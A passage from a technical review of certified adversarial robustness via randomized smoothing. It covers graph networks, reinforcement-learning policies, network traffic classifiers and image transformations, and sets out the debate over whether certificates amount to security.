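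AuditVotes also discards the network's low-confidence votes. The table shows certified accuracy on Cora-ML, in per cent. The two deletion columns use p₋ = 0.8 and p₊ = 0, and the two addition columns use p₋ = 0.6 and p₊ = 0.2.

| Method | Deletion noise, no attack | 20 deletions | Addition noise, no attack | 20 additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity-aware smoothing | 78.1 | 48.8 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
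| With SimAug | 79.3 | 61.4 | 75.0 | 71.2 |
| With SimAug and the confidence filter | 81.1 | 66.7 | 75.2 | 71.3 |

The bottom row is not reliable, because the theorem for graphs uses the winner's share of the retained votes, a step that Khilji and colleagues showed to be invalid for the image version. The middle row has no filter and keeps the full guarantee. For additions, leaving out the filter makes almost no difference, because nearly all of the improvement comes from SimAug.

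The gain is large, but it may come from making the links irrelevant. The noisy graph has about 560 random links for every two or three real ones, so it contains little information about the real links, and SimAug rebuilds the graph from the features. On PubMed, a larger citation graph, accuracy with SimAug was 80.0% both without an attack and against 20 added links. A classifier that ignored the links would also have the same accuracy in both cases, and its certified radius against link changes would be unlimited.

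Large deletion certificates raise the same question. Only about 5% of papers in Cora-ML have more than 16 links, so an attacker with 20 deletions can remove every link from almost any paper. A certificate for 20 deletions therefore proves that the classifier would give such a paper the same label without any of its links. That is valuable if the links are untrustworthy, but a fair test would compare these methods with a good classifier that uses only the features. The threat model also assumes that the attacker cannot change features and can add links only between existing nodes, so the certificates do not cover a fraudster who can rewrite a profile or open new accounts.

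Partition voting offers a deterministic alternative. GNNCert (2024) uses a hash function to assign each link to one of several subgraphs. A network then classifies the node in each subgraph, and the results are counted as votes. One changed link affects one vote, so with 20 subgraphs, a lead of more than 14 votes guarantees the prediction against seven added or deleted links. SimAug helps here too, because each subgraph has few links. Lai and colleagues report that on Cora-ML it raised ordinary accuracy from 68.3% to 77.0% and certified accuracy at seven links from 65.1% to 74.2%.

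A successor, AGNNCert, certified 83.0% of the test products against 30 changed links on a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products, with the links divided into 100 parts. Its ordinary accuracy was 84.2%. Adding links between similar products raised these figures to 83.6% and 84.8% and increased the total running time by about 3%. The graph has about 62 million links, so each part has only about one link for every four products. Many of the votes must therefore rely mainly on the product's own features.

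### Intercepting messages

An attacker who controls an account can usually rewrite its whole profile. Certificates that count changes to individual words or attributes hardly help, because replacing every feature of one paper in Cora-ML could take up to 2,879 changes. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) instead counts the nodes the attacker controls and allows any change to their features.

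Their noise deletes each link with probability p_d and hides all the features of each node with probability p_a. As with masked words, no class's share of the vote can change by more than Δ, which here is the probability that at least one message from a controlled node reaches the target. The leader is therefore safe if

pA − Δ > pB + Δ.

Computing Δ requires knowing how messages travel through the graph, which a black-box certificate does not use. A message from a node ℓ steps away along a single path arrives if the noise leaves the node visible and keeps all ℓ links, which has probability

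(1 − p_a) · (1 − p_d)^ℓ.

With p_a = 0.794 and p_d = 0.31, this probability is 0.14 for a direct neighbour and 0.10 for a node two steps away, or 0.15 if two separate two-step paths connect that node to the target. When the attacker controls several nodes, Scholten and colleagues assume they are the ones with the highest probabilities and combine those probabilities as if they were independent, which they prove never underestimates the attacker's influence. If every node has a single path to the target, the certificate can cover at most four direct neighbours or six nodes two steps away, because Δ must stay below one half.

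Certification is also fast. On Cora-ML, it took 17 seconds with 2,000 noisy copies, and using more copies didn't improve the results because Δ limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous.

Removing links from a graph leaves an attacker fewer paths. Scholten and colleagues cut the number of directed links in Cora-ML from 15,962 to 14,606 and certified considerably more nodes against attacks from two steps away, and accuracy stayed at about 80%. The result assumes that the attacker changes the features after the pruning and cannot influence which links are removed.

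The calculation treats the links as known, so the certificate does not cover new paths to the target that an attacker creates by adding links. The certificate therefore suits a hijacked account whose connections are already recorded better than a fraudster who can add links by paying anyone. Scholten and colleagues also warn against testing such methods on nodes that the network saw during training. A network can memorise the answers for those nodes and ignore all messages, which makes it look perfectly robust.

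### One altered graph for all predictions

An attacker who wants to misclassify many nodes must do it with a single altered input, as with the pixels of a street scene, but ordinary certificates cover each node separately. Suppose three papers in distant parts of a citation graph are each certified against four changes, and the attacker may make ten. The separate certificates then guarantee none of the three predictions. But changing all three would take at least five changes near each paper, or 15 in total, so at least one prediction must stay the same.

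Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, turn this argument into an optimisation problem. The attacker distributes a limited number of changes over the graph to break as many individual certificates as possible. Only changes within two steps of a node count against its certificate, because a two-layer network does not use anything further away. Solving the problem exactly is too slow for large graphs, so they let the attacker make fractions of a change. The guarantee remains valid because this gives the attacker more freedom. The calculation took 0.3 seconds on Citeseer, another citation graph, and 336 seconds on PubMed.

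On Citeseer, the average certified radius for deleted words rose from 7.18 to 351.73. Each radius limits deletions across the whole graph, and the average weights each limit by the share of papers certified at that limit, so the figure does not mean that a typical paper can lose 352 words and keep its answer. In a test on Cora-ML that required at least half of the papers to keep their answers, separate certificates allowed at most six deleted words, while the collective certificate allowed 39.

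Further limits on the attacker can strengthen the result, even if the individual certificates cannot represent them. When the attacker could delete 1,000 links across Cora-ML, a limit of one deletion per paper more than doubled the certified share. Such a limit is reasonable if the attacker has to compromise each account separately.

The method does not help against added links. An attacker could connect any two papers, so a change anywhere could affect any prediction. A collective certificate guarantees how many predictions will stay the same but not which ones, so it is little use to someone worried about a particular account.

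It also needs a network in which each answer depends on a small, fixed part of the input. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to models that use the whole input but rely mostly on nearby parts, such as networks that assign a class to every pixel. The method smooths each answer with its own noise, which is light near that answer's pixel and heavy far away.

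For example, an image can be split into a left and a right half. The answer for a pixel in the left half uses noise with σ = 0.25 on the left and σ = 1 on the right, and the answer for a pixel in the right half uses the reverse. If each answer wins 90% of the vote, a change confined to one half needs a length of at least 0.32 to overturn that half's answer. Overturning both answers takes a change with a length of at least 0.44 across the whole image, so an attack with a length between 0.32 and 0.44 can overturn at most one.

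### Control policies and attackers who adapt

A control policy is a rule that turns observations into actions. A game-playing agent, for instance, observes the screen, makes a move, receives a reward and then repeats the cycle. An attacker who can alter the observations, perhaps by interfering with a camera, wants to lower the total reward. One wrong move changes the observations that follow, so certificates for the observations in an undisturbed run don't cover an attacked run after that move.

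The Gaussian theorem requires the attacker to choose the whole change before the noise is drawn, so it can't certify an agent in a game simply by treating all the observations in a run as one long input and adding Gaussian noise to each. The attacker can watch the agent's first move, infer something about the noise that influenced it, and use this to plan the next change. The attacker might stop once the agent happens to make a mistake, and use the remaining budget only in runs where the agent is doing well. The attacked observations then no longer follow a shifted Gaussian distribution, as the original proof requires.

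Aounon Kumar, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proved in 2022 that the formula nevertheless survives. In their method, policy smoothing, the agent adds fresh noise to every observation. Let B limit the ℓ2 length of all the attacker's changes taken together, and let p be the probability that an undisturbed run earns at least a given reward. Under attack, this probability is still at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ ).

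A two-step run shows why. Suppose the attacker shifts the first observation by a length δ₁, and q is the probability of success given what the agent then sees. The attacker has √(B² − δ₁²) left for the second step, and the ordinary theorem limits how far this can reduce q. The largest reduction it allows is the same as if the second step were a single Gaussian number that had to stay below a threshold, and the attacker shifted that number by a fixed √(B² − δ₁²). The attack in this simpler version is fixed in advance and has total length B, so the ordinary theorem applies to it. For longer runs, the argument works backwards from the last step. Adaptation therefore cannot push the probability of success below the ordinary limit, provided the attacker doesn't know the noise in advance.

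Suppose a pole-balancing task gives one point per step for up to 200 steps, and the noisy agent reaches 150 points in 95% of runs and 200 points in 80%. With σ = 0.2 and B = 0.1, an attack can lower these probabilities no further than 87% and 63%. The average total reward under attack is therefore at least 150 × 0.87 + 50 × 0.63, or about 163 points, even though individual actions may change.

The budget covers the whole run, so a length of 0.1 spread evenly over 200 observations allows a change of only 0.007 in each. Changing every observation by 0.1 would require a total budget of 1.41, and the bound would then be practically zero. Policy smoothing therefore suits brief interference better than a permanently compromised sensor. Kumar and colleagues obtained useful guarantees in simple environments, including pole balancing and the video games Pong and Freeway.

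CROP, which Fan Wu and colleagues published in the same year, can certify single actions. It applies to agents that estimate the long-term value of each action and choose the highest. CROP averages these estimates over noisy copies of the observation. If q₁ and q₂ are the two highest averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the action stays the same for any change shorter than

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)).

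This is the Gaussian formula with values in place of votes. For σ = 0.1 and values of 0.70 and 0.65, the radius is 0.007. Small gaps between values are common in long tasks because a single move rarely decides the outcome. Knowing the earlier noise doesn't help an attacker, because the certificate covers every change to the current observation within the radius, and the exact averages don't depend on any particular draw. But CROP has to estimate those averages by sampling, so a certificate can be false. If each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false certificate in 1,000 steps can reach 63%.

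CROP can also certify the total reward when the environment is deterministic. It works out which actions an attack could cause at each step, follows every resulting branch and takes the lowest total. The number of branches can grow exponentially with the length of the run. Fan Wu and colleagues tested CROP on pole balancing, two Atari games and a driving simulation, and found that actual attacks often came close to the certified limits. Both methods certify against changes to what the agent observes, but not against changes to the environment itself, such as an attacker putting an obstacle on the road.

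### Delays and dummy packets in network traffic

Traffic classifiers try to recognise malware or identify applications from the sizes and timing of packets, even when the contents are encrypted. An attacker can delay packets, pad them or insert dummy ones. Delays and padding change the packets' timing and sizes, while dummy packets lengthen the sequence, so neither Gaussian noise nor random deletion alone covers the whole attack. CertTA, which Jinzhu Yan and colleagues published in 2025, combines noise for both kinds of change. Delattre and colleagues describe it as an ad hoc method for traffic, based on a principle similar to that of the worst-case certificates for language models.

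A simplified calculation shows how two kinds of noise can work together. Suppose the noise adds a Gaussian error to each packet's arrival time and then deletes each packet with probability p. As in RS-Del, the noise removes all r of the attacker's dummy packets with probability pʳ, and the ordinary Gaussian bound then applies to the delayed traffic that remains. For delays with a total ℓ2 length of ε, class A therefore keeps at least

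pʳ · Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ε/σ )

of the vote. With p = 0.9, pA = 0.95 and σ = 20 milliseconds, the certificate covers delays with an ℓ2 length of 33 milliseconds if there are no dummies, and 23 milliseconds if there are three. Seven dummy packets would rule out a certificate at any vote.

Such a certificate covers the right kinds of change but only small amounts of them. An ℓ2 length of 23 milliseconds, spread evenly over 100 packets, is a delay of 2.3 milliseconds each. An attacker who controls the sending computer can easily delay packets by more than that or insert dozens of dummy packets, as long as the connection still works. The Gaussian bound may also be weaker than it could be because it covers impossible changes too, since an attacker on the route can delay a packet but cannot make it arrive before the sender sends it.

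## Does a certificate make a deployed system secure?

A certificate protects a deployed system only against changes to the input within a stated limit, and it does not show that the system's answer is right. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) conclude that certified robustness does not yet amount to security and may give users a false sense of it. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) had argued that certificates are a way out of the cycle in which new attacks defeat each new defence. The two papers largely agree on the mathematics but differ on whether real attackers will stay within the limit and how users will understand the guarantee.

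### Can a certificate reveal an attack?

Researchers measure certified accuracy on clean test images with known labels. A deployed system has no label to check against, and someone may already have altered the input it receives. Cullen and colleagues prove that a certificate does not show whether an input has been altered, because an altered input with a wrong answer can have a certificate too.

Mangal and colleagues prove a seemingly opposite result, that an input certified at run time is not an adversarial example. Suppose the attacker can change an input by at most 0.5, and the system certifies the input it receives at radius 0.5. The original input is then within the certified region, so both inputs get the same answer and the attacker has not changed it. If the attacker can make a change of 0.8, the original may lie outside the region and the argument fails.

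Cullen and colleagues accept this conclusion for an attacker with a known limit, so the two theorems are compatible. They add that the shared answer may still be wrong. The main difficulty is that the system never sees the original input, so it can't check how far the attacker has moved it. Mangal and colleagues also note that a failed check guarantees nothing. If a system rejects uncertified inputs, an attacker can exploit this to make it reject too many.

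Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, ignored the limit and altered images in ways that were large in ℓ2 length but hard for a person to notice. Smoothed classifiers gave wrong answers on these images with sizeable certificates. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.65 for the altered images and 0.47 for natural ones. On ImageNet, the altered images had the smaller average radius at the two higher noise levels (0.38 against 0.61 at σ = 0.5), although Ghiasi et al. say that altered images had larger radii on average throughout.

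The certificates are still sound, because each one correctly guarantees that images near the altered image get the same answer. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) explains that one counterexample inside the certified radius refutes a certificate, whereas a robustness figure from tests already allows for individual failures. Khilji and colleagues found such counterexamples in a system with a confidence filter. Ghiasi and colleagues' images lie outside the certified region of the original, so they don't refute its certificate, but they do show that a large radius is not evidence of a correct answer.

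Mangal and colleagues' other theorem avoids the problem of recognising attacks and needs no check at run time. If a model's certified accuracy is 64% at radius 1.0, no attacker limited to that radius can push its expected accuracy below 64%, provided that changes within that radius never alter the correct answer. The test data must also resemble the inputs the system will receive. Cullen and colleagues doubt that results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet transfer to other data, and De Palma warns that certified accuracy may not hold if the inputs shift strongly.

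### Changes that an ℓ2 limit leaves out

Cullen and colleagues also say that an attacker can negate a certificate by using a different distance. Their own theorem supports a weaker conclusion. For inputs with d coordinates, an ℓp certificate of radius r still covers ℓq changes smaller than

min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) · r.

A certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 also covers ℓ1 changes up to 1.0. It covers ℓ∞ changes only up to 1/√d, where d is the number of input dimensions. This radius is very small for large images, but the certificate is still valid within it.

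Mangal and colleagues defend ℓp limits as a minimum requirement because a model whose answer depends on changes nobody can see is unsafe for security-critical work, whatever else an attacker might do. They also doubt that anyone can formally define the set of all images that mean the same thing to a person. A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once.

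Some everyday changes can be described exactly, however, and an ℓ2 limit excludes many of them. The smoothing results for ImageNet stop at an ℓ2 radius of 3. If a 224 by 224 pixel image has a white upper half and a black lower half, turning its central circle by 1° switches a thin wedge of pixels on each side between black and white, and this change has an ℓ2 length of more than 20. Adding 0.4 to every value on a scale from 0 to 1 gives a length of 155.

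### Smoothing over blur

*TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) handles such changes by randomising the transformation. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, with weights from a bell curve of variance α. Blurring an image by α and then by β has the same effect as blurring it once by α + β. If the smoothed classifier takes a vote over randomly blurred copies, the attacker's blur therefore shifts the random amount of blur, as an ordinary attack shifts the centre of the noise distribution. The proof has to deal with only one number, the amount of blur, however many pixels the image has.

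Blur can't be negative, so an exponential distribution suits it better than a Gaussian. Its density is proportional to e^(−s/m) for amounts s ≥ 0, where m is the average. The proof for Laplace noise carries over, so with two classes the answer stays the same under an added blur of a as long as

a < −m · log(2(1 − pA)).

For m = 10 and pA = 0.9, this certifies up to 16 units of blur.

This certificate starts from the clean image, but a deployed system may receive one that is already blurred. It then needs a guarantee about the less blurred original, which further blurring can't recover. The densities still overlap enough to show that A keeps at least e^(−a/m) · pA of the vote at the original. This lower bound is a majority only if a < m · log(2pA), which limits the certified blur to 5.9 units instead of 16. Even a unanimous vote would certify only 6.9.

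In *General Lipschitz*, Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2024) bound how fast the smoothed scores change as the transformation's parameters change. For shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction on ImageNet, they certified 49% of images, compared with 28% for TSS. For blur, both methods reached 59%. The certified share was much lower for combined changes, falling to 6% for one combination of contrast, brightness and shifts. They attribute these low figures to excessive smoothing, which often leaves the correct class with less than half of the vote. Their method requires transformations that combine exactly, so it doesn't cover rotation.

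### Why rotation needs an extra step

After a rotation, the old pixels no longer line up with the grid, so software interpolates, computing each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby old pixels. Two turns of 15° average the pixels twice, so the result differs slightly from a single turn of 30°. The argument used for blur therefore fails for rotation, because it needs the two amounts to add up exactly.

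*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) uses two layers of smoothing. The outer layer votes over random angles. The inner layer adds Gaussian noise to the pixels, and its ℓ2 certificate covers the interpolation error. If the angles have a standard deviation of 30° and pA is 0.9, the Gaussian formula gives a radius of 38°, as long as the interpolation error stays within the inner certificate. The method supports Mangal and colleagues' argument that ℓp robustness is a foundation for certifying robustness to other changes.

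TSS covers the range of rotations with ordinary ℓ2 certificates. It rotates the image to many sampled angles and certifies an ℓ2 ball around each result. The certificate is valid for the whole range if every rotated image in between lies inside one of these balls. To check this, TSS measures distances at a finer set of angles and uses a Lipschitz constant to bound how much the squared distance can change between them. For example, if every ball has a radius of at least 0.5 and every image in the range is within 0.4 of the nearest sampled one, no angle in the range can change the answer. Only the coarse angles require running the network, so the finer ones add little computation.

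Rotation causes another problem at run time. Rotating a received image back does not restore the original, so certifying the received image against further rotation does not show that the original would get the same answer. Mangal and colleagues' run-time theorem avoids this problem because it uses a symmetric distance. Fischer and colleagues note that most rotation certificates guarantee only a level of accuracy over a test set, not the answer for an individual received image.

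They propose two remedies. One uses training images to find a limit on the interpolation error that holds for nearly all images. The other uses the received image to calculate a range of possible values for each pixel of the original, but this can take a lot of computation. With the first method, they certified that the classifier gave 91 of 100 rotated MNIST digits the same answer as the originals, and that answer was correct.

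The table shows Li, Weber and colleagues' ImageNet results, in per cent. The undefended network's ordinary accuracy was 74.4%.

| Change | Certified with TSS | TSS accuracy under attack | Undefended accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, variance up to 36 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 8.2 |
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| Rotation, ±30° | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Scaling, ±30% | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |

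For blur and brightness, even the certified accuracy was far above the undefended network's accuracy under attack. For rotation, the two networks did about equally well under attack, and for scaling the undefended one did better. An attacker who can choose only an angle or a scale can search the options fairly thoroughly, so these attack results are more informative than those for changes to individual pixels. Certification took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds per image on ImageNet.

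### Letting the data choose the changes

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) tries to certify realistic changes to an image without specifying a particular transformation. For each image, the method finds 500 similar training images, measures how they differ from one another and adds noise only in the directions of those differences. In recognising smiles in celebrity photographs, it certified 86% of images at σ = 1.0. Smoothing with ordinary Gaussian noise certified 45%, because the classifier had collapsed to answering "no smile".

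The comparison is between changes of different sizes, because σ multiplies the spread among similar images in the new method, whereas ordinary smoothing applies the same σ to every pixel value. The new method's certified region also contains only changes that lie entirely in the chosen directions, so it excludes most pixel-level attacks, however faint.

The guarantee also assumes that the noise keeps the shape computed from the original image. A deployed system that receives an altered image would have to compute the shape from that image, and the proof does not cover the resulting difference in noise. Súkeník and colleagues identified this difficulty for noise that depends on the input.

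### Do published radii help an attacker?

An attacker can use a certified radius to rule out changes that cannot work. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that an attack using this information succeeded with smaller changes than comparable attacks did, reducing the median size by more than 10%. The result does not undermine the certificate's soundness, because the successful changes lie outside the original input's certified region. Smaller successful changes also help researchers, because they give a tighter upper limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

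The paper advises operators to keep both the radii and the vote shares confidential, though the guarantee doesn't depend on secrecy. Confidentiality may slow down an outsider, but anyone with a copy of the model can compute the radii.

### The price and the evidence from practice

Mangal and colleagues argue that accuracy and certified robustness need not conflict. They prove that if inputs with different correct labels are always at least 2ε apart, there is a perfectly accurate function whose margin divided by its Lipschitz constant equals the exact distance to the decision boundary. But the theorem does not show how to train such a function, and current networks fall far short of it. Even the largest LipNeXt model trained for radius 1 classifies fewer than half of ImageNet images correctly.

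Mangal and colleagues consider smoothing too slow for run-time certificates because it needs so many samples, and recommend Lipschitz networks instead. Cullen and colleagues reply that many processors can compute the votes in parallel, each needing only enough memory for the model. This shortens the wait without reducing the total computation. They also complain that users have little basis for choosing a method, since the main competition for neural network verifiers leaves out both smoothing and Lipschitz networks.

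The evidence suggests that certified defences are used mostly in research prototypes. Mangal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that these defences were not widely adopted, and Cullen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that certification projects remained at low technology readiness levels. According to De Palma's 2026 paper, branch-and-bound verifiers are too slow to check each input in real time. Measuring certified accuracy before release is more practical, because the computation can be done offline.

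Cullen and colleagues consider the objection that even a limited guarantee improves security. They answer that users who believe a model is certified may neglect other safeguards. This is plausible, but they support it by analogy with privacy guarantees and do not measure how users of certified models behave. For the software, they recommend following OpenDP, an open-source differential privacy project that checks both its code and its proofs. Such checks could catch the rounding and sampling errors that produce false certificates even when the theorem is correct, but they would not stop an attacker from exceeding the certified limit.
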